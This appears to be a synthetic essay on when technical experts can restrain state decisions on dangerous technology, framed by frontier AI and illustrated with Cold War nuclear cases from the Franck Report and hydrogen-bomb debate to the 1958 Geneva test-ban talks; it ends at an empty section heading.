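# When technical experts can restrain state decisions on dangerous AI development

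## What it means for experts to restrain a state

Since 1945 scientists have asked governments to hold back from several technologies whose dangers they understood better than anyone in office, including particular nuclear weapons and missile defences, germ weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and some experiments on living organisms. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar requests about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Political scientists treat such efforts as part of the wider question of how far knowledge can change what a state does when the people who have it hold no formal power over the decision.

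That lack of power makes the apparent successes puzzling. A physicist can calculate what a warhead will do to a city, but a president, a party secretary or a legislature decides whether to build it. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book *Unarmed Forces*, wrote that institutions in both Washington and Moscow tended to dismiss the scientists who opposed the nuclear arms race as "amateurs". Yet both governments later signed agreements of the kind these scientists had wanted. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), three physicists who took part in the disarmament efforts of the 1980s, credit their profession with important contributions to public debate and government advice. They add that large changes in policy generally come only after long struggles by coalitions. Participants are poor judges of their own importance,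 and a treaty that follows a campaign may have had other causes.

### Degrees of restraint

State restraint is a government's decision to delay, limit or forbid a technology that it could otherwise pursue, or to submit it to outside checks. This definition excludes a government that fails to build a weapon because it lacks the money or engineers, and one that drops a design its own generals no longer want.

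Nuclear arms control offers examples of most degrees. In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared a unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests, a delay he could end whenever he chose. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement of 1972 set a limit by letting both sides keep their long-range missiles but freezing the number of launchers. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, so a complete ban on one activity served as a partial limit on the larger programme. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further than any of these by abolishing a whole class of missiles and letting each side inspect the other's sites. Inspection is one form of verification, the technical means by which each party to an agreement checks that the others keep it. The Biological Weapons Convention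 of 1972, by contrast, outlawed an entire category of weapon but provided for no inspections.

Researchers can also restrain themselves. A biologist may put off an experiment, or an engineer may refuse to join a weapons project. This does not bind the government, which can hire someone else or order the work done in its own laboratories. It restrains the state only if officials turn the researchers' pause into a rule, or if the state cannot replace those who refuse.

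### How advisers gain influence

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts come to influence governments. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and how policy could alter it, and standards for judging evidence. They also share a policy aim, which they pursue believing that people will be better off for it.

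A group must have all of these traits to be an epistemic community. Economists as a whole are a profession, since they share methods but no political purpose, though the Keynesians among them might qualify. Haas also distinguishes whale scientists from the managers of the whaling industry, who had an economic interest to defend, and from environmentalists, who lobbied for a cause. He argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would not. This test is demanding and hard to apply from outside, since people who have worked for a cause for years seldom say in advance what would make them abandon it.

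Experts begin to influence politicians when politicians cannot tell how a physical or social process works, or what will happen if they interfere with it. Politicians do not need scientists to guess at a rival's intentions, because they have their own rules of thumb for that. But a minister who does not know whether a gas released at ground level will damage the ozone layer does not know where the country's interest lies, or even which political allies to look for. Leaders may still fail to notice how little they understand. Haas thinks that it often takes a crisis or shock to overcome institutional habit, and that a scientific finding can itself be the shock once it reaches the news.

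When leaders do ask, the experts explain the likely results of each course of action and rule some courses out, so much of the decision may be made before any politician takes part. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Leaders then delegate more of the work, and members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where they can turn their assumptions into routine procedure. That procedure may outlast both the crisis and the politicians who first asked for help. If the community has members in several countries, they bring the same understanding of the problem to several governments, each of which can press it on others.

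Haas does not claim that this always happens. Leaders expect to stay in control even when they delegate. When experts split into rival camps, officials tend to settle the matter on political grounds, and earlier studies of American policy had found that scientists had only slight and passing influence. The special issue included more favourable cases, including Haas's own study of the ozone layer, but its study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War suggested that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. A weapon in the middle of an arms race is very far from meeting that condition. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticised most researchers for applying the concept narrowly, to groups of scientists.

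Haas's theory is about experts' political influence, and he says explicitly that a consensus among them need not be true. A united and well-placed community could persuade a government to give up a useful technology or pursue a dangerous one.

### Domestic structure

Haas explains why a leader might turn to experts but says less about why the same experts, making the same argument, succeed with one government and fail with another. Much depends on whether experts have access, meaning a regular way to put their case to the people who decide. Access depends on how politically centralized the decision is. A decision is politically centralized when one leader or a small circle makes it and few other bodies can block or reopen it.

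Scholars who wrote about cross-border networks in the 1970s expected them to matter most in democracies and on subjects other than national security. By that reasoning, Soviet arms policy was among the least promising targets. In a 1995 chapter, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista set out to explain why Soviet and American scientists could influence it anyway. His article *The paradox of state strength*, published the same year, reported that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success with Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence during the 1980s. As the Soviet system loosened after 1989, the advocates became freer to promote their policies but less able to get the government to carry them out. When power was more concentrated, few people could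 reach the leader, but he could act on what those few told him.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to extend the study from Nikita Khrushchev's time to Boris Yeltsin's. He concluded that scientists, physicians and other activists who worked across borders "at times" played a crucial role in moving Soviet policy away from hard-line responses and towards moderate ones, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. In a later lecture, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), he said that respect for scientists gave the Soviet ones privileged access to the leadership, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for access.

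Evangelista developed this argument with Thomas Risse-Kappen, a German political scientist, who held that any such network needs both a channel into the political system and partners inside who can build a winning coalition. To show how these requirements differ, Risse-Kappen traced the idea of "common security" through three countries. This was the claim that neither side in the Cold War could make itself safe by making the other feel threatened. West European peace researchers and Social Democrats had developed it in the 1970s. In the Soviet Union it affected policy less than four years after an international commission under Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, published a report on it in 1982. In West Germany it took about ten years to spread through parties, churches and trade unions, but eventually even the conservative Christian Democrats accepted much of it. American supporters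 of arms control easily found a hearing in Congress, but common security remained a minority position in the United States.

Evidence from three countries about one idea is a thin basis for a general rule. The Soviet result also depended on Gorbachev, whose rise the theory does not explain. Under Leonid Brezhnev, who ruled through the same centralized system, the same kind of contacts had almost no effect on foreign policy. Risse-Kappen acknowledges that a leader disposed to listen had to come to power first. We can use domestic structure to predict how much policy will change if a leader listens, but not whether he will listen.

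Suppose physicists in two rival states conclude that a missile now under design would tempt each side to fire first in a crisis. In the open state, they find allies within weeks. One physicist testifies to a legislative committee, another talks to a newspaper, and the committee cuts the missile from the budget by two votes. The manufacturer and the air force spend the next year lobbying the committee, an election replaces three of its members, and the committee restores the funding. The physicists then have to win another vote to stop the missile.

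Their colleagues in the closed state can't get the ruler to listen for eight years, because he takes advice on missiles from the man who designs them. The next ruler has known one of the physicists since university. After an evening's conversation with this physicist, he cancels the missile, and nobody else is in a position to object. Four years later he falls from power, his successor sends for the designer, and the factory reopens within a month.

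In a real case, it also matters whether the programme or the restraint needs approval, because dispersed power helps the side trying to block it. The missile in the open state needed money every year, so every committee that could refuse the money gave the physicists another chance to stop the programme. But the United States Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, so a minority of senators can block a restraint that depends on a treaty, even if the hearings are open.

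### Centralized programmes

Political centralization is different from programme centralization, which gathers technical work into one state-directed and usually secret project. The two often occur together, but either can exist without the other. The United States built its first atomic bombs in a single secret project while keeping its elections, Congress and press. The Soviet Union under Khrushchev had a single party leadership, but several missile design bureaus competed for its favour.

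Political centralization affects how many people the experts must persuade, while programme centralization affects who is in a position to persuade them. Centralizing a programme can make it harder for experts to win the argument but easier for the government to act on it if they do. Scientists inside a secret project know the facts and may sit close to the officials in charge, but secrecy rules stop them from taking the argument to legislators or newspapers. Outsiders can speak freely but lack the data. If the state also runs the only laboratory in the field, an insider who objects may lose the only place where they can do the work. But a government can stop a single project with one order, whereas stopping work spread over dozens of firms or institutes requires rules, inspectors and enforcement.

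### The explanation from power and interest

A sceptic can accept everything above about access and still deny that it matters much. The sceptic would argue that governments pursue security and wealth, stop when stopping serves those aims, and get from their scientists reasons for what they would have done anyway. This debate usually centres on the end of the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained of a "striking asymmetry" between dozens of elaborate models of how ideas affected Soviet policy and only a few bare accounts of the economic and other material pressures on the Soviet Union. They place Evangelista's book in the literature on ideas. If they are right about the asymmetry, ideas may look decisive partly because researchers have studied them more.

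A signature on a treaty does not prove that a government wanted restraint. States often use arms-control negotiations to advance their own competitive agendas, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). A government may be glad to accept a ceiling on a weapon in which its rival is ahead, and glad to have eminent physicists praise the result. Haas acknowledges that leaders may use experts as cover, seeking advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, to defend a decision to wait, or to have someone to blame if things go wrong. He adds that such experts sometimes move policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind.

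Risse-Kappen replies that material pressure alone does not explain which policy a government chooses. Economic decline gave the Soviet leadership a reason to change course, but several courses would have eased the burden, and an account based on power alone can explain Gorbachev's choice only in hindsight. Evangelista himself lists rough nuclear parity, the cost of the arms race and the memory of the Second World War among the conditions that favoured cooperation. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Power and interest often better explain why a government became willing to consider restraint at all, while the experts' influence is easier to defend as an explanation of the form, terms and timing of that restraint.

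### Five questions for any case

Judging a claim that experts restrained a state requires knowing who made the decision. The person who signed may have had little choice, and a committee chairman or budget official may have had a veto that the signing did not show. It also helps to know who could have reopened the decision afterwards.

The next step is to establish what access the experts had to those people. Some advise from the inside, through official committees, government posts and private counsel. Others apply outside pressure through publication, petitions, the press, legislatures, courts or a refusal to work. Experts from rival states may also deal with each other directly, outside or alongside diplomacy, which can bring a government information that its own officials lack or withhold. These routes can interfere with one another, since an adviser who publicly denounces a policy may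 soon lose the advisory role.

Experts may agree about the physics but disagree about what to do, and a government that wants to go ahead needs only a few respectable dissenters. Still, experts probably don't need to agree completely to restrain a state. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) found that the American arms-control community was made up of several factions with common ground against shared rivals.

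Judging experts' influence also requires knowing who opposed them. Opponents may include armed services, weapons laboratories, companies and other scientists, who also have access to decision-makers, sometimes better access than the experts have. Prevailing over a determined military establishment is much stronger evidence of influence than prevailing on a matter that no powerful body cared about.

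The hardest question is whether the state would have acted as it did without the experts. Haas recommends tracing what the members of a community did and when, identifying the credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and then trying other explanations for the same decision. He also advises comparing countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and the years of its activity with the years before and after. The answer will often not be a simple yes or no, because experts may have brought a decision forward, widened it or made it possible to verify in a state that would have done something similar without them.

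In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, drafted a report on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had been meeting since 1957. In the draft, which Evangelista found, he listed six agreements that he believed had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Millionshchikov was active in Pugwash and was reporting its achievements to his own academy. Even if the proposals came before the treaties, his list cannot establish whether the two governments would have reached the same terms without them. That test requires records of what their leaders read, whom they heard and what else they were considering at the time.

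## American atomic scientists and the hydrogen bomb, 1945 to 1954

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme, because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about two months before the project's first test. Some of the scientists then began to ask whether the United States should use the bomb against Japan, and what other countries would do once they knew it worked.

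### The summer of 1945

In early June a committee of seven met under the physicist James Franck at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) estimated that other nations could catch up with the United States in eight to ten years, however well it kept its secrets. They argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and doubted that anyone would trust a country that had prepared an atomic bomb in secret and used it without warning. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. To readers who thought an agreement impossible, they argued that the United States should delay the start of the race and use the time to build up a stockpile.

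They were already late, because on 1 June the Interim Committee, a small group advising the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had concluded that the bomb should be dropped on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee heard from the project's scientists mainly through a panel of four physicists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June the panel acknowledged in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that their colleagues disagreed with one another. The four could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in political and military problems, but officials still treated their answer as the scientists' answer.

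Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born member of Franck's committee, tried to bypass the panel. That spring he had taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to President Harry Truman (Nuclear Museum, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). In July he wrote a petition instead. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. To win more support, Szilard softened the text. The new version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The final Chicago version carries 70 names by one count and 67 by another. Howard Gest, a chemist who had signed at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, later searched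 the archive and found about 152 signatures on three petitions, 67 of them from Oak Ridge (*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*).

Secrecy limited how many people could sign the petition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, told workers only what their jobs required, and many did not know that they were making a bomb. Officers at Oak Ridge stopped the petition's circulation because it implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition.

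Szilard reluctantly agreed to send the signed sheets through official channels. Compton gave them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who gave them to Groves. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August, and Stimson's staff filed them. A 1946 War Department memorandum, which Gest reproduces, gives the reasons: the proper authorities had settled the question, the scientists had already given their views through the panel, and Truman was out of the country. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

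The Army also chose how to describe opinion in the laboratories. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported a ballot of 150 people. Fifteen per cent wanted the bomb used in whatever way was militarily most effective, 46 per cent wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 per cent wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers. Nichols added the first two figures and concluded that 61 per cent favoured military use. Adding the second and third gives 72 per cent who wanted Japan to have another chance before full use. Since nobody had defined a military demonstration, the ballot supports either reading.

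The petition would probably have changed nothing even if Truman had read it. He later told an aide, Clark Clifford, that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. By 1 August the Allies had published surrender terms at Potsdam and the Japanese government had declined to accept them, so an official reading the petition literally could have said that its main condition had been met. Gest himself thought the project had too much momentum for a late petition to stop it.

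### Civilian control and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public, and they were more successful. The War Department supported a bill that would have allowed serving military officers to run atomic energy. Scientists from the project's sites formed a federation and lobbied in Washington for civilian control. Senator Brien McMahon sponsored a rival bill, which Truman signed in August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It put the weapons programme under an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians and created a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers to advise them.

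Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* credits the federation with some initial success, but says the scientists kept little control. The Act classified whole categories of nuclear information by default and gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material. It also established a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress, which McMahon was chairing by 1949. The scientists had helped change who managed the bomb, but this was not state restraint, because they had not persuaded Congress to build fewer bombs.

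Early in 1946 Oppenheimer was the leading scientist on a board that drafted a plan for international control of atomic energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, would have had an international authority own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no great power could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

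Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode in 2021 for its bearing on AI. According to Hatz's 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they regard 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when influential people seriously considered giving up a national monopoly. They attribute the plan's failure to the developing Cold War, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American political manoeuvring. Another study covered by the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had unusual influence over what Washington first proposed but had no channel to Joseph Stalin, whose consent the plan required and whose own bomb project was under way.

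### The advice against the "Super"

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. The news revived interest in the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which American physicists had been considering since 1942. An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. The Super would use one to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Deuterium was cheap, and designers could make the explosion larger by adding more of it, but they did not yet know how to ignite it.

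On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed an effort as large as the wartime project, if necessary. Teller, Lawrence and another physicist, Luis Alvarez, were soon making the same case at the Pentagon, with McMahon's help. Truman apparently first heard of the Super that month, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. At Strauss's request, the question went to the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to two later presidents, wrote in The New York Review of Books that until then the committee's technical advice had almost always been decisive.

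Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949; the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. They supported other work on nuclear weapons, recommending studies of how to produce more fissionable material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They gave the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, a better than even chance of working within five years, but warned that nobody could be sure a design would work without building and exploding it. The bomb could devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would kill civilians on an even larger scale than the atomic bomb. No member would endorse a high-priority programme, and all eight thought an all-out effort wrong "at the present moment".

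Members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about what the country should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. In their annex they called it a possible "weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack with its existing atomic stockpile, and that it could set an example by holding back.

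Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex that condemned the weapon more harshly than the majority did, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Their diplomatic proposal was also more practical. They would have made American renunciation depend on the Soviet response, and they wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. The pledge could be roughly verified without inspectors, because a country could not develop the weapon without testing it and others would probably detect the test.

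The commissioners divided as well. In the memorandum Lilienthal sent to Truman on 9 November (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), he, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against development. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. All five accepted that the Soviets could probably build a Super about as quickly as the Americans, and that by 1956 an American one might add little to the area that American bombs could destroy. Smyth pointed out that Truman could reverse a decision against development more easily than a full-speed programme.

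### Truman's order

McMahon answered the advisers in a letter to Truman, published as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He thought they contradicted themselves, because if the Super could do no more than existing bombs, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was a wholly new order of destruction, its military value had to be decisive. By his figures, one Super might destroy 1,000 square miles, which would otherwise take about 143 atomic bombs. He dismissed the Fermi-Rabi pledge as "mere paper" and said he had heard that distant instruments could not detect traces of hydrogen fuel after an explosion. The Commission had told Truman that it believed the first Soviet test would be detectable. Experts could have examined this disagreement, but nobody asked them to before Truman decided.

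Two weeks after the Commission's memorandum, Strauss (1949) argued in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that a "government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds. He also weakened one of the more frightening arguments against the bomb by correcting the commissioners' warning that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. Later studies had put the number at many hundreds.

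Truman asked for advice from Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Acheson, who was now Secretary of State. The three met only twice. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would produce Soviet restraint. Meanwhile, Johnson sent Truman a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who wanted a determined effort but not a crash programme. Bundy recounts that by 19 January Truman thought the paper "made good sense".

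Truman was also trying to prevent a public argument. The Spectator (1950) reported that Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had let the secret slip on television on 1 November. Almost nobody noticed at first, but by mid-January leading journalists were writing about the bomb. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January, the three advisers recommended that Truman proceed. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when told they could, he replied that there was no choice.

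In his letter to Lilienthal that day (*Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950), Truman ordered work to determine whether the weapon was feasible. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. The scientists still did not know how to build the weapon. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), written that August, left open whether any such weapon was possible or worth its cost. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach in 1951. The United States set off its first multimegaton explosion on 1 November 1952, and the first Soviet thermonuclear test followed within a year.

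### Why the advice failed

Political centralization does not easily explain why the advisers failed, even though one man made the decision in secret. They sat on a statutory committee, most of the commissioners agreed with them, and their recommendations reached the president in writing. A wider circle of decision-makers would not clearly have helped. The Joint Committee in Congress was preparing to press for the bomb, and its chairman was the senator who had championed civilian control in 1946. The scientists had found allies in Congress when they wanted civilians to run the programme, but persuading it to forgo a weapon that Moscow might build would have been much harder.

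Public opinion is difficult to judge because Truman acted before there was a public debate. Lilienthal believed that Americans already placed too much faith in atomic weapons. Bundy thought any president who unilaterally renounced the Super would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviets then appeared to have built one. He also found no audible complaint afterwards about how Truman had made the decision. A public campaign might have changed some minds, but there is little reason to assume the public would have sided with the advisers.

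Rivalry with Moscow explains more. Even the commissioners who opposed the bomb told Truman that the Soviets could probably make it. The case for unconditional restraint therefore depended on how Stalin would respond, which was outside the physicists' expertise. Haas's point that politicians have their own rules of thumb about a rival's intentions applies here. According to Bundy, neither Oppenheimer nor Conant gave solid reasons for expecting the Soviets to follow an American example of restraint, and he found no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated.

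The advisers may still have been right that America could safely wait. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that their advice had been basically correct. He argued elsewhere that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet thermonuclear test to begin its own programme and still matched the Soviet one in time, protected meanwhile by its much larger atomic stockpile. York made these judgements knowing how both programmes had turned out. His analysis shows that an immediate programme was not militarily necessary, even though rivalry with the Soviet Union made it politically dangerous to refuse one.

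Because scientists disagreed, officials who favored the bomb could cite respectable physicists, but Truman seems to have relied more on the Joint Chiefs than on Teller. The division inside the advisory committee also did harm, because nobody developed the minority proposal from Fermi and Rabi. They had outlined what Bundy called a thermonuclear test ban. It answered the objection that defeated the majority, since the United States could still build the bomb if the Soviets refused or broke the pledge. The committee accepted strict secrecy about its advice and, as Rabi later regretted, left the lobbying to the bomb's supporters. The staffs of Truman's three advisers kept to their own agencies' concerns. Even George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had.

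Stalin might well have refused a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, as he had rejected the Baruch Plan. But a test ban would not have required inspectors on Soviet territory, and American scientists could have continued theoretical work while Washington waited for an answer. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the options he was given but never saw the best one. A more open process would probably still have ended with an American hydrogen bomb, perhaps after an offer to ban it. Secrecy and the small circle around Truman better explain why nobody made that offer than why he approved the bomb.

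### The Oppenheimer hearing

By the end of 1953 Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and Nichols, who had helped send Szilard's petition up the Army's chain of command, was its general manager. That December Nichols sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Most concerned his past association with communists, much of which the government had known about for years. But one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's order. The Commission suspended his security clearance, and a three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954.

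The committee's 1949 advice was now evidence in Oppenheimer's security hearing. In extracts published in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer explained that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. The board's counsel, Roger Robb, quoted the majority annex's statement that "a super bomb should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that this opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort. Robb also attacked Oppenheimer's claim that the committee had been unanimous, because Seaborg, who was absent, had written beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back. Teller testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

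The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission upheld the decision by four to one, with Smyth, who had also opposed the Super, dissenting. The majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations and denied that his opinions on the bomb had counted against him, but the charges had included his advice. Without a clearance, he no longer had access to the information he needed to advise. The Secretary of Energy vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

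Other scientists had faced milder forms of the same pressure. In July 1945 Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for information he could use against Szilard, the petition's organiser (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). Few of the petition's signers continued in weapons work after the war; some could not get clearance and others did not want it. The FBI and a congressional committee later investigated members of the scientists' federation.

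Scientists continued to advise the government after the hearing, and some continued to dissent. Rabi defended Oppenheimer before the board and went on advising the government, including President Dwight Eisenhower, who brought scientists into the White House in 1957. Teller kept his influence in Washington, though many physicists shunned him. It is hard to measure how many others softened their advice, since people rarely record what they decide not to write. But after 1954, any scientist with a security clearance had reason to worry that a candid opinion might be held against them years later.

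## The test ban and missile defence treaties in Washington, 1957 to 1973

In the mid-1950s the scientists who advised President Eisenhower on nuclear weapons came mainly from the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, led by Lewis Strauss. A separate Science Advisory Committee had existed since 1951, but it could reach the president only through the director of the agency that housed it. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead long distances. Eisenhower met the committee eleven days later, and its chairman, Isidor Rabi, urged him to appoint a science adviser. In November Eisenhower chose James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 1 December he moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), with Killian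 as chairman.

PSAC had 18 members, 11 of them physicists. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based partly on interviews with the participants, reports that some of them held opinions Eisenhower's inner circle had not heard before. But PSAC was not a disarmament lobby, as much of its early advice was about how to build better missiles and find enemy submarines. One member, Hans Bethe, had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos.

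### Fallout and the demand for a test ban

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with more than twice the expected force. Radioactive debris, or fallout, landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Researchers in several countries began tracing fallout into food. They were especially worried about strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium and so passes into cows' milk and then into children's bones.

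The average dose was small, but scientists disagreed about how dangerous it was. The chemist Linus Pauling argued that radiation probably had no safe minimum, so a tiny risk spread over the whole world could harm many thousands of people. Edward Teller and the physicist Albert Latter played down the danger in a 1958 book and argued that the country needed more tests. Jacobson and Stein criticise both Pauling and Teller for presenting political judgements as science, since no measurement could show whether the risk was worth taking. They add that policy might not have changed at all without people of such strong convictions.

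In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an immediate agreement to stop nuclear testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from 43 countries. He had also signed the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. In July 1957, 22 people from both blocs did so in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton lent them his house. Fallout was among the first subjects they discussed. The Pugwash conferences that followed became the main contact between American and Soviet scientists, although nobody who attended could negotiate for a government.

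Eisenhower, following the Atomic Energy Commission's advice, was never convinced that fallout was a great danger. The campaign affected him by making tests diplomatically damaging, particularly after the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own on 31 March 1958. That spring he proposed a conference of experts on how to detect tests. According to Jacobson and Stein, one motive was to quieten public opposition so that the United States could carry out the tests it had planned for the summer.

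### The Geneva Conference of Experts

By then Eisenhower had his own scientists to consult. In January a PSAC panel had asked for studies of what each country would lose from a test halt and whether anyone could monitor one. Bethe led a working group with members from PSAC, the Commission, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In March the group told the National Security Council that about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, backed by inspectors and some overflights, could identify every nuclear explosion there except some small underground ones. The CIA's member thought that far fewer stations would do, because even if they missed some small tests, the risk of detection might deter the Soviets from running a serious programme. The group disagreed on whether a halt would help or harm the United States militarily.

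PSAC took up that question in April at an air force base in Puerto Rico. It concluded that a halt to testing would preserve the American technical lead for at least several years, and that the country could not otherwise keep this lead (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959). It wanted an agreement as soon as possible after the summer's tests. Unlike Oppenheimer's committee, which had asked Truman in 1949 to give up a weapon, PSAC was telling Eisenhower that restraint would keep America ahead.

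The experts, from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries, met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, a PSAC member, led the Western panel. The experts found underground explosions the hardest to identify. A test in the air leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, but a contained underground test sends out little except a tremor, and earthquakes also produce thousands of tremors. One way to tell the two apart is by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so every seismic station should record a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so some stations record a push and others a pull. With a small explosion, background noise hides the first movement unless the stations are close.

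The number of stations therefore depended on the smallest test that the governments wanted to detect. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet side, proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. Western scientists estimated that this network would identify only 5 per cent of one-kiloton underground explosions, half of five-kiloton ones and 90 per cent of 20-kiloton ones. Two Americans, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would require about 650 posts. The British physicist William Penney then presented a compromise, which the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* described as 160 to 170 ground stations and about 10 on ships. Even with this network, the experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. They agreed that inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

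Fisk suggested describing all three networks and leaving the choice to governments, but Fedorov would accept a report with only one. Fisk asked Washington whether Penney's version carried an acceptable risk and got no answer. The experts adopted it anyway. In effect, a few scientists with minimal instructions had decided how much undetected cheating the United States would tolerate. Jacobson and Stein call this a poor way to make a decision, but they also think the divided American government might never have entered negotiations without a push like this. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if talks began. They opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain soon stopped testing for almost three years.

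### Hidden tests and on-site inspections

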